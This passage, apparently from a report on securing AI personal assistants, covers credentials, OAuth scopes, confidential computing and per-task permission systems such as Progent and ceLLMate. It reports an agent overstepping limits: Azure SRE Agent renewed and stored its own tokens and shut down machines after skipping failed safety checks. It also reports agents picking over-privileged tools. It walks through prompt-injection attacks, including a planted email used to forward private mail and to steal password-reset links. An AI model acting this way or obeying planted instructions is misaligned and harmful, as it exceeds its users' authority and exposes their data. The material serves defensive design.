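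A provider's employees or contractors may read users' data as part of their normal work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations* is about ordinary chats, but OpenAI may also train its models on what dots do and on data from connected apps. Users on personal plans can prevent this training by switching off "Improve the model for everyone". Muse's users can also opt out of having Meta train on their data.

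A provider is also a more attractive target than any one user. The research firm Sensor Tower counted 2.5 million downloads of Muse in its first 13 days. Each user's virtual machine contains both the agent and the user's data, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026). Breaking into one machine exposes one person, but an attacker who took over the software that manages the machines could expose far more people than someone who broke into a single OpenClaw gateway.

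Employers, by contrast, complain that they can't see what the assistant does. An employee can connect Muse to a work mailbox or give it an API key (a password for programs) for a business service. Columbus found no way for a company to view this centrally, although Muse shows each user a record of its actions. Some companies watch for the "Allow" screens that connect one online service to another, but this misses API keys, which don't involve such a screen.

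VentureBeat tested such a connection with a personal Google account, and Muse added a row to a live spreadsheet in nine seconds. The test didn't cover a company-managed account, so it doesn't show whether an employer's other controls would have blocked the change.

### Keeping the provider out

Confidential computing lets a program run on someone else's machine without the machine's owner being able to read its data. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area created by the processor. The processor encrypts the memory in this area with a key that only the processor can access, so an administrator who copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

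Encryption isn't enough, because the provider could load a program into the protected area that sends everything back to the provider. The user's device therefore has to check the program first, which it does by a procedure called attestation:

1. As the protected area starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in it. Changing the software would change the fingerprint.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's manufacturer put there.
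3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of software it trusts.
4. If they match, the device sends its data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute works on this principle. It handles requests to Apple's AI features that are too demanding for a phone. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* explains that Apple publishes every version of the software it runs on these servers so that outsiders can inspect it, and that the user's device accepts or rejects each server. The user therefore doesn't have to trust Apple's claim about which program is running. Google announced a comparable service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, starting with features on its Pixel phones.

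Meta already has such a system for WhatsApp. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them, but a user who wants an AI summary has to send readable text to a server. Meta processes this text in protected areas on AMD processors and Nvidia's AI chips. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of this system. One lesson is that developers must include all critical data in the fingerprint and never trust data left out of it. Otherwise, a provider could change an omitted setting without changing the fingerprint.

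Meta has promised to extend the idea to Muse with a "Confidential VM", which would run each user's virtual machine in a trusted execution environment. Users would keep the access keys on their own devices, so neither Meta nor anyone else could open the data. Muse launched without this protection, but Columbus reported on 22 September 2026 that Meta still planned to deliver it later that year.

This is a harder job than summarising WhatsApp messages. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* describes the WhatsApp system as stateless, meaning it keeps nothing between requests. Apple's service also discards the user's data after answering. Muse has to store the user's files and credentials for months and use them even when the user's phone is off. At those times, the virtual machine would need to be able to use its keys without Meta being able to use them.

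The model needs protection as well. Sheasha says Muse sends limited data out of the virtual machine for the model to process and for telemetry (information about how the software is performing). If the model runs on ordinary servers, Meta could still read the emails that Muse works on, however well it protects the virtual machine. To prevent this, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for running the model itself with confidential computing. Such a system can protect the user's inputs and the model's answers, the model's weights, or all three.

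Researchers have also found attacks on the hardware used for confidential computing. Unmitigated Risk argues that these don't discredit the approach, because they show that there is now a boundary for attackers to test. That is fair when the alternative is a written policy, which an insider can break without attacking any hardware. But users must trust the chip's manufacturer to keep ahead of the attackers.

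Confidential computing would not protect the traveller from the stranger's email. The agent has to read the mail to work, so it sits inside the protected area with the private messages. If it follows the planted instruction, it can send those messages out through the connections it uses for everything else. Keeping the keys on the user's phone would also make the phone more valuable to a thief, and losing the phone could lock the user out unless Meta provided a safe way to recover access.

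The table compares a cloud assistant with a local one that uses a model in a data centre, as most local assistants do. "Accounts" means the mailbox, calendar and other services the user has connected, subject to any limits on those connections.

| Placement | A hijacked agent can reach | Malware on the user's main computer can reach | The AI provider can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own login | Nearly all the user's files; accounts; sites where the browser is signed in | The same files and sites; often the assistant's stored credentials | Text sent to the model |
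| Local virtual machine | Shared folders; accounts | The user's files, including shared folders; possibly the assistant, through its app | Text sent to the model |
| Spare computer | Files on that computer; accounts | The user's files; the assistant, if it accepts messages from that computer | Text sent to the model |
| Temporary cloud container | Files uploaded for the session; accounts | The user's files; the assistant, through a signed-in browser | The conversation, uploaded files and whatever the connectors return |
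| Persistent cloud computer | The stored workspace; accounts; sites where the cloud browser is signed in; local files if an app shares them | The user's files; the assistant, if the malware steals the app's token | Technically, everything stored there, including credentials |
| Persistent cloud computer with confidential computing, as Meta plans | The same as without it | The same as without it, and possibly the access keys | Nothing stored there if the protection holds; text sent to the model, unless the model has the same protection |

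## Credentials, permission scopes and the agent's identity

Wherever an assistant runs, it needs a credential to use its user's mailbox. Many users give it their password, which NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes as common with both personal and work logins. But a password gives access to the whole account, and the service may be unable to tell the assistant from the user. Large services therefore let users connect a program without sharing the password.

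### From consent to token

The usual method is a standard called OAuth. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of a user who lets an online calendar read an itinerary from an airline. Connecting an assistant to a mailbox works in much the same way:

1. The assistant's software opens the mail service's own page in the user's browser and asks for certain scopes, such as reading mail.
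2. The user signs in on that page, sees what the software is asking for and presses "Allow". The assistant never sees the password.
3. The service sends the software a temporary code through the browser, and the software exchanges the code for an access token.
4. The software attaches the token to each request. The service checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the request.

The service may also issue a refresh token, which the software uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. South and colleagues note that OAuth's designers needed access to continue while the user is away. An assistant can therefore start dealing with a cancelled flight at two in the morning, but a permission granted once may also last for years.

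Permission scopes are a firmer limit than instructions to the model, because the service enforces the scopes. An attacker's email can cause a model to attempt a deletion, but the mail service will reject the request if the token permits only reading.

### What email scopes can separate

Google publishes the scopes that a program can request for Gmail. These are the ones that matter most for an assistant.

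| Gmail scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | See labels and headers, such as sender and subject, but not the body |
| `gmail.readonly` | Read all messages and settings |
| `gmail.send` | Send mail, without reading any |
| `gmail.compose` | Manage drafts and send mail |
| `gmail.modify` | Read, write and send mail, but not delete it permanently without going through the trash |
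| `mail.google.com` | All of the above, plus immediate permanent deletion |
| `gmail.settings.basic` | Change settings and filters |

Permissions to read, send and permanently delete email can be granted separately. If Summer Yue's assistant had held a read-only token, it could have suggested what to delete but couldn't have deleted anything. Withholding the settings scope is also worthwhile, because an assistant could use it to create a filter that hides messages from the user's bank, and the filter would keep working after the user disconnected the assistant.

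Gmail's scope for managing drafts also permits sending, so Gmail won't enforce the draft-only access that many cautious users would want. Another program has to enforce it. Nylas, a company that connects developers' software to mail services, recommends "create drafts only" access for an assistant whose user reviews every reply, and tells developers to enforce this with Nylas's own permissions. The user then depends on Nylas to apply the limit.

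Google's scopes don't let a user limit a program to one sender or a range of dates, such as only the airline's messages or only this week's. The closest are the scopes for add-ons, small programs inside Gmail that can view messages while the user is interacting with the add-on. These work if the user has the airline's notice open, but they wouldn't let an assistant read a notice that arrives while the user is asleep.

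The narrowest scopes that would work for the cancelled flight are `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send`, which together let the assistant read every message in the account and write to anyone. Google advises developers to request the narrowest scopes they can, but the developer of a general assistant has to choose scopes before knowing what the user will ask for.

### How a mailbox opens other accounts

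A read-only token for a mailbox can expose someone's other accounts, because other services use the mailbox to check who someone is. Suppose the stranger's email has hijacked an assistant that can read mail and load web pages. The stranger goes to an online shop, enters the traveller's email address and clicks "Forgotten password". The shop emails a reset link to the traveller. The assistant finds the link and sends it to the stranger, for example by loading a web address that contains the link's text. The stranger then sets a new password and orders goods on the saved card.

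Even if an assistant only reads mail, as its scope allows, it effectively has authority over every account that accepts a link or code sent to that mailbox as proof of identity. No consent screen could list these accounts, because the mail service can't identify them and the user has probably forgotten some.

This attack fails on any account that also requires proof of identity from outside the mailbox, such as a code from an app on the user's phone. Reset links also tend to expire quickly, so the attack works only if the assistant checks the mail often. The `gmail.metadata` scope would hide the link, but also the text of the airline's notice.

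Software between the mailbox and the assistant could hold back password-reset emails, but it would miss some because companies word them differently. A simpler precaution is to register important accounts under a second email address whose mailbox the assistant can't read. This works with today's permission scopes, but the user has to change the address on each account.

### Short-lived and narrowing tokens

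An access token usually works for whoever presents it. NIST warns that people often leave tokens and API keys unprotected in settings files and logs, and that API keys typically give broad access with no scopes. If a token expires within an hour, a thief who finds it in last week's log cannot use it. Another protection, DPoP, requires the software to prove that it also holds a secret key, so a copied token is useless by itself. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse in September.

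A short token lifetime does little against a hijacked assistant, which holds a valid token and can forward private messages in seconds. DPoP, which ties a token to a key, doesn't help either, because the requests come from the software that holds the key.

An agent may also find its own way around an expired credential. Microsoft describes an early test of Azure SRE Agent, its agent for looking after cloud systems, in which the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired. The agent worked out the login procedure from its own source code and asked a researcher to complete a login, which the researcher did. It then saved the new access and refresh tokens to its disk for later use. The agent did this to finish its task, not because an attacker had directed it to.

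Another remedy is a token that its holder can narrow but never widen. An assistant with access to the whole mailbox could give a helper agent a token that covers only the airline's messages and expires at noon. The helper could narrow it further, to one booking, before passing it to another tool. If a planted instruction took over the helper, the helper could reach only the airline's messages. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that aims to reduce authority at each handover in this way. It also points to Rich Authorization Requests, which let software request more specific permissions than a standard scope allows.

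The service that receives a narrowed token has to recognize the limit and enforce it. Gmail has no scope for a single sender, so it won't accept a token narrowed to the airline. The main assistant also keeps its broad token and has to read the helper's report. Anthropic warns that if a main agent trusts a helper's report more than it would trust the original text, a planted instruction has a new way to reach the main agent.

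### Credential brokers

A broker keeps the real credential where the agent can't reach it and attaches it to outgoing requests. Muse's substitute credentials work like this. Microsoft built a stricter version for Azure SRE Agent after the incident with the expired token. The agent's tools request a login in the usual way, but receive a meaningless string that works only through the broker. Each string works once, in one tool call, for one destination and one operation. The agent can't use a string issued for saving code to one repository on another.

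This works well against theft, because the real credential never enters the agent's files, memory or logs.

But some secrets appear in the ordinary data an assistant reads. Azure SRE Agent once found a login secret that a customer had left in a code repository. It repeated the secret in its report and stored a copy in its memory, along with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before the model reads them. Similarly, even if the broker protects the mailbox token, the assistant can read a reset link in the mailbox that opens the user's account at a shop.

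A broker also can't tell whether a permitted request is a good idea. Microsoft had told the agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent had all the permissions it needed to shut the machines down, and it went ahead because it remembered a similar case in which doing so had been safe.

In the flight example, the broker would attach the mailbox token to a request to forward the private messages, just as it would for the note to the colleague. Microsoft's broker can tell two GitHub repositories apart because their web addresses differ. It can't tell emails to different recipients apart this way, because every outgoing email goes through the same mail service and the recipient's name is inside the message.

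South and colleagues recommend having the booking service store the payment card and enforce a spending limit, rather than giving a model the card number and asking it to stay within a budget. A single-use card gives some of this protection without the booking service's help, because the card issuer accepts the number for only one payment, usually up to a set amount. Anyone who steals the number afterwards can't spend with it. Before that payment, a hijacked assistant can still use the number to buy the wrong flight, since the issuer sees the shop and the price but not what the traveller asked for. Single-use cards are also awkward for hotels and car hire, where a second charge may follow the first.

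### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program a "confused deputy" if it has legitimate authority and misuses it on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging information. One customer, who had no right to change the billing file, gave its name, and the compiler overwrote the file using its own permission.

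Hardy argues that the code for writing debugging information was correct when programmers wrote it, and became unsafe only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some of its programs soon needed more than two.

The assistant with the cancelled flight is in a similar position to the compiler. The stranger can't read the traveller's private messages, but the assistant can, and the stranger asks it by email to forward them. The assistant is more easily confused than the compiler because the request arrives in the text of an email, while the compiler received the file name in the place meant for one.

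Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries the authority to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for an output file instead of the file's name. The customer had no capability for the billing file, so they could not give one to the compiler. In the same way, the traveller could give the assistant one capability for the airline's messages and one for writing to the colleague. The stranger's email could mention an outside address, but that would not give the assistant authority to write to it.

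This solution has two limits in the flight example. First, someone has to choose the capabilities before the errand starts, when the assistant may not yet know which airline or colleague is involved. Second, Hardy's compiler would use each capability as its programmers intended, but a hijacked model can choose the wrong one from those it holds. For instance, it could send the colleague the airline's messages with a false explanation.

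Microsoft faced a different form of the problem because a whole team shares Azure SRE Agent. A junior member could ask the agent to do something only an administrator may do, or teach it a habit that would affect an administrator's later session. Microsoft therefore sets up each session's tools, memory and credentials according to the role of the person asking, and the agent can't add to that person's authority. This would help a family or an office that shares one assistant. It wouldn't stop the stranger's email, because the traveller is the person asking and is allowed to forward private messages.

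### An account of its own, or the user's

People who build and use agents disagree about whether an assistant should have the user's authority. Some would treat it like a new colleague, who gets their own account rather than someone else's email password. Other people then forward it messages and share folders with it as the work requires. Others reply that a personal assistant is useful because it acts for one person, and that those it contacts, such as airlines and friends, expect to deal with that person.

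Acting as the user can mean sharing a password or connecting through OAuth, and these have different consequences.

| | The agent's own account | A token for the user's account | The user's password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | What the user shares or forwards, plus whatever builds up in the agent's account | Everything the scopes cover | Everything the user can do there |
| Audit | The agent's name is on its actions | The service can record which program acted, but people who receive messages see the user's name | The agent's actions look like the user's |
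| Revocation | Disable the agent's account | Cancel the token | Change the password and end open sessions |
| Usefulness | The user has to share things first, and some services won't deal with the agent | Works unattended in any service that offers suitable scopes | Works on most websites, including those with no connector |

Suppose the assistant has its own email address. The traveller sets their mailbox to forward anything from the airline, shares free and busy times from their calendar, and provides a single-use card. Forwarding can limit the assistant to email from one sender, which Gmail's scopes can't do. The assistant can't read the stranger's email, the private messages or the password reset links, because they stay in the traveller's mailbox.

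The arrangement has drawbacks. The traveller has to know in advance which airlines matter, and forwarding everything to avoid this gives up most of the protection. The colleague may ignore the message because it comes from an unfamiliar address. Strangers who learn the assistant's address can still write to it, although there is much less for them to steal.

Separate accounts matter most when someone has to find out what went wrong. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft warns that logs may record which tool an agent called but not who authorised the call or under what role. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named human owner and a written purpose, and recording whom the agent was acting for. If several agents share a password, investigators can't tell which one acted, and nobody can cut off one agent without changing the password for all of them.

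Microsoft advises organisations to keep an agent's identity the same across tasks and put time limits on its permissions. The agent normally has very little access, gets more for a specific task, and loses it when the task is done. The extra access needs an expiry date, because temporary access without one tends to become permanent. Reading and changing things should be separate roles, and each service should check the agent's permissions on every call rather than rely on an earlier check. Microsoft also advises organisations to rehearse shutting an agent off and repairing the damage from likely failures, such as unintended changes.

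This is sound advice for a company with staff to carry it out, but a person at home has no administrator, and most of the services they use don't offer accounts for agents. NIST similarly says in its August post that businesses that deal with the public have little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself. It expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

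Anthropic's engineers ask whether an agent should have an identity of its own or inherit the user's permissions, and suggest that the answer "may be a blend of the two". South and colleagues had already designed one such blend in January 2025. It extends OAuth and a related login standard, OpenID Connect, with three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the user, as in an ordinary login.
- An agent-ID token identifies the agent, and may describe its abilities and limits.
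- A delegation token, signed by the user, refers to the other two and authorises the agent to act. It can also contain the agent's permissions, an expiry time and a way to cancel it.

An airline that received these tokens could confirm that an AI agent was acting for this passenger and that the passenger had allowed it to change this booking. South and colleagues also suggest separate credentials for work and private life, so a service could refuse an assistant that tried to use work documents to fill in a personal form.

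The design would make auditing and revocation much better, but only with services that adopt it. It helps less against prompt injection. A delegation token that lets the assistant send mail is still valid when an injected instruction makes the assistant forward private messages. For this reason, South and colleagues want strict limits on the resources an agent can use. They propose that a model translate the user's plain words into those limits for the user to check, but they leave testing the translation's reliability to future work.

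### The state of the standards

NIST has not yet produced a standard for agent identity. In February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which consists largely of questions, such as whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or change with each task, what counts as strong proof of an agent's identity, and how to issue and cancel its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for an Identiverse conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

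NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the comments and opened an online collection of resources. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), still lists the project as soliciting comments, and the centre has yet to draft a project description. The centre plans to demonstrate how existing standards apply to agents, mainly in businesses. For consumers, NIST mentions early work on credentials that tie an agent to its user. This work is by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords.

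Many assistants connect to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic reported in July, in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), that downloads of MCP's developer kits had passed 400 million a month. The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), build on OAuth and tie each token to one server, meaning one connector. A server must reject tokens issued for any other server and must not pass on the tokens it receives. A malicious calendar connector therefore can't use its token on the mail connector.

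However, authorization is optional in MCP, and these rules cover only connectors that the assistant contacts over the web. A connector that runs as a local program takes its credentials from the computer's settings, where a hijacked assistant may be able to read them.

Under the specification, software should also follow least privilege by requesting only the scopes it needs. When an operation needs more, the server replies with the missing scopes and the software asks the user for a new token. But the new request should include all the scopes the software requested before, so that it keeps access it may need again. An assistant that reads mail on Monday and sends a message on Tuesday will still hold both permissions on Wednesday, when it needs neither. The rule spares users repeated consent screens, but the assistant accumulates permissions as it is used.

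The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers acknowledge a larger gap in a roadmap updated on 16 November 2026. They write that authorization assumes "a person with a browser at consent time", but agents increasingly work for users who aren't present, or start helpers that should have less authority than the agents themselves. Existing servers cope by using pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens. The maintainers plan to finalise DPoP and define how an agent can identify itself or show that a user has delegated authority to it. The group that will do this work is still forming, and the next version of the specification, originally planned for December, is now due on 30 March 2027.

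## Deciding what each task may do

Even a well-designed credential sets only the outer limit of what an assistant can do. The traveller's mailbox token gives the same access whether the assistant is rebooking a flight or summarising newsletters, so someone or something has to decide how much of it each task may use. That can be the agent itself, the user, a second model that checks the agent, or ordinary software that enforces rules.

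### Why one set of permissions is too large

If an assistant uses one set of permissions for all its errands, it has more access than it needs for nearly every one. The excess tends to grow as the assistant takes on more kinds of work, because a new errand may require more permissions but never removes any. For example, once the traveller lets the assistant pay bills, it can also make payments while summarising newsletters.

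Excess permissions are most dangerous when one task needs a permission that another does not. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that sends email. An agent needs it when the user says "email Alice an update", but not when the user asks for a summary of unread mail. During the summary, the tool mainly gives an attacker a way to get data out.

### Leaving the choice to the agent

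The simplest arrangement is to give the agent all its tools and rely on it to use only what each task needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested how well this works in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026). They wrote 544 scenarios in eight areas, including business, healthcare and databases. Each scenario had one task and six simulated tools. Any of the tools could complete the task, but three had more power than it needed. In one illustration, the user asks about the calendar, and the agent can use either a tool that reads only the calendar or one that also reaches email and files.

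The researchers made each weaker tool fail at first with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and gave the agent up to five turns. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the weaker ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B was the worst, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

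Errors caused much of the problem. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It cut one Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's share of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege lowered that share to 27% for Qwen3-8B.

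These results come from simulated tools that always had a weaker substitute, and real services may not offer one. The rates also depend on the set-up. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models. Among the models that had previously exceeded 30%, DeepSeek-v3.2 fell from 31.8% to 18.6% and Llama-3.1-8B from 55.9% to 12.9%.

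They mainly tested whether an agent chooses better if it knows how powerful each tool is. They labelled every tool with a class and a cost, such as "administer, cost 9/10". Separately, they tried telling the agent to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most.

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
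|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the early use of powerful tools but barely changed how often the model eventually used one. In a typical run, it tried each weaker tool once, got three errors and then turned to a powerful one, although retrying any of the weaker tools would have worked. Irrelevant labels, which gave each tool's response time, didn't reduce over-privileged choices in any of the models.

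Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never chose a powerful tool too early, but without the instruction it finished only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried the three weaker tools once each, then stopped and reported the errors. An assistant like this would be safe to leave rebooking a cancelled flight overnight, but if the airline's website briefly failed, the traveller might wake up without a booking.

Better habits also stop helping once a planted instruction has taken over the model, because the attacker then chooses the tool.

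### Asking the user

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew. Experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users did, but also interrupted it more often.

To test how carefully people review a coding agent's requests, it is better to plant dangerous requests among the ordinary ones than to measure the approval rate, which may be high because most requests are harmless. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Paid testers may be less careful than people whose own files are at stake, but even if people at work caught three times as many, they would still miss more than half.

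According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 62% of users had also avoided permission requests, either by using the mode that skips them or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips requests.

Claude Code's sandbox is a safer way to reduce the interruptions, and it cut permission requests by 84%. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability.

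### Letting a second model decide

In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The user's permission rules still apply first, but auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command, because the agent could use it to bypass the classifier.

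Anthropic says auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted. At that rate, roughly one overeager action in six would go ahead. Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) reports that auto mode also blocks 0.4% of safe actions, or about one in 250.

Hyrax reports that the classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. Anthropic argues from this and other research that auto mode is safer than how a typical user handles permission requests. That seems right for coding, though it is easy to be safer than people who approve nearly everything.

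Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version made it the default on every plan. A project's settings files can't turn on auto mode, so a stranger who wrote the project can't decide how closely Claude Code supervises the agent.

All these figures come from coding, and only some are likely to hold for an assistant that runs errands for people who don't program. Approval fatigue probably carries over, since it comes more from the number of requests than from their subject. The 84% reduction probably doesn't, because a sandbox can avoid many requests when much of the work stays in one folder, as a coding agent's does. Rebooking a flight means changing a booking, making a payment and sending a message, which all have effects outside any sandbox.

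But those are only three actions, and the traveller can judge each one if the request shows it in full. An assistant that asked only about these would interrupt its user far less than the original Claude Code did.

An assistant's actions may be harder for a classifier to judge than a programmer's commands. A command that erases a disk looks dangerous in almost any setting, but emailing a bank statement is routine if it goes to the user's accountant and theft if it goes to a stranger, so the classifier would need to be able to identify the accountant. A 17% miss rate is also more serious for an assistant, because its actions are usually harder to undo.

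### Progent and policies that can't widen unnoticed

Rules can settle many cases without anyone's input, as they do in Muse's Sentinel and the Custom Rules for dots, but someone has to write them. In Progent, a model writes the rules for each task, and ordinary software enforces them.

Progent sits between the agent and its tools and checks every tool call. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs, such as allowing a message only to a particular recipient. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Shi and colleagues explain it with a user who asks an agent to do what an email from Alice says:

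1. The model writes the first policy from the user's request alone. It allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The email turns out to be a to-do list that asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the workplace chat app Slack. The model proposes adding tools to read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post the summary. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the Slack name. The model then narrows the policy so that the agent can post only to that name, and the change takes effect automatically.
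4. The agent reads the recent emails. One of them contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address.
5. If the agent obeys, it calls the tool for sending email, which no rule allows. Progent blocks the call and returns an error, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

Progent tells narrowing from widening by comparing the calls that the current and new policies allow. A new policy takes effect automatically only if the current one already allows every call that the new one would allow. To check this, an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, looks for a call that only the new policy would allow. If one exists, the change needs approval. An attacker's email might fool the model that writes the policies, but any change that widens them would still need approval.

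Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent still completed about as many tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests the software approved every request to widen a policy, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when the first policy was never updated. None succeeded when a person reviewed each policy and every update that widened one, and only 6% of updates needed that review.

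These are strong results, but the set-up favoured Progent in some ways. In the AgentDojo tests, the agent could always use non-sensitive read-only tools, so the results mostly show how well Progent limits what an agent does, not what it reads. The researchers also left out two attacks that steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Progent isn't designed to stop such attacks, because they use only calls that the task needs. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, an old model. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most attacks even without Progent, which lowered the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

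Rebooking the cancelled flight would require widening the policy at least once. From "rebook my flight", the model can write a policy that lets the assistant search for the cancellation notice. The assistant has to find the airline's name and the colleague's address in the traveller's accounts, so the permissions to change the booking and write to the colleague have to come later. By then the assistant may also have read the stranger's email, and someone must work out whether that email or the airline's notice led to each request for more permissions. If the traveller is asleep, Progent can refuse all such requests, which may stop the errand, or approve them all and lose part of the protection.

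### ceLLMate and policies for a browser

Progent depends on tools whose names and inputs have clear meanings. An agent that operates a web browser may instead have a tool that clicks at a given point on the screen, and the click could open an email or delete it, depending on the page. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by checking the requests the browser sends to websites. An online shop, for example, accepts an order only if the browser sends it a particular kind of request, whatever the agent clicks.

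The system works in five steps:

1. A website publishes an "agent sitemap", which gives a name to each request that matters for security. On Amazon, these might include "ViewCart" and "PlaceOrder".
2. The website's developers or another trusted party write small policies using these names, such as one that allows a purchase up to a chosen amount.
3. When the user types a task, a model predicts which websites it needs and chooses the smallest sufficient set of policies for each. The model sees only the user's words and the descriptions of the policies, so text on a web page can't influence the choice.
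4. The user reviews the policies and any amounts, and confirms them.
5. A browser extension checks each request against the policies. The permissions stay fixed until the user changes them.

A spending limit of $50 per order would still let an agent place two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can also count requests and allow only one order.

Meng and colleagues tested how well three models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, choose policies for 209 shopping, travel and software tasks. Each model chose exactly the right policies more than 94% of the time in every category. They did less well on the 32 shopping tasks where they also had to fill in details such as a price limit, getting everything right between 81% and 97% of the time.

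To test enforcement, the researchers assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent. They ran 12 scripted attacks on GitLab, a service for storing code, while the user's task was only to comment on an issue or upvote it. The attacks included deleting projects and stealing access tokens, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. This confirms that ceLLMate can block actions outside the policy, which every attack required. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent allowed to comment could still write something harmful.

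ceLLMate also needs websites to publish sitemaps, and without one the user has no more protection than before. It gives no permissions for vague requests either. "Purchase a coffee maker" fails because it doesn't name a shop. "Rebook my flight" would fail for the same reason, so the traveller would have to find the airline's name before asking for help.

### Predicting too little or too much

A model that chooses permissions based on a request can omit some that the task needs or grant some that it doesn't. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, the user wants a new wishlist on the John Lewis website with a sofa that costs less than $300. The model let the agent create the wishlist but not add anything to it, so the agent couldn't finish the task. The model also let the agent add items to the shopping cart up to a price limit, which the task didn't require.

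Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. The *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares models that predict which permissions a task needs. RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for the job, removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11% but left more risk from unnecessary permissions. The study recommends being strict about high-risk permissions and generous with low-risk ones. For the flight, that could mean readily letting the assistant see free and busy times but making it very hard for it to get permission to send mail.

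Users notice when an assistant's permissions are too narrow, because the task fails, but they may never notice excess permissions unless someone exploits them. A company that responds to complaints will therefore tend to broaden its assistant's permissions.

Attack tests can miss excess permissions too, because they record only what the agent tried to do. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a defence would allow calls that the agent never made. In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to update a standing payment after a landlord's notice raises the rent. A planted instruction tells the agent to use the same tool to redirect another payment to the attacker. If the model ignores the instruction, an ordinary test records a success, even if the defence would have allowed the theft.

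Sharma and colleagues give each unnecessary call a weight for the harm it could do. A harmless read counts as 1, and an irreversible action that affects other people or money counts as 27. They then calculate:

leakage = weight of the unnecessary calls that the defence allows ÷ weight of all the unnecessary calls tested

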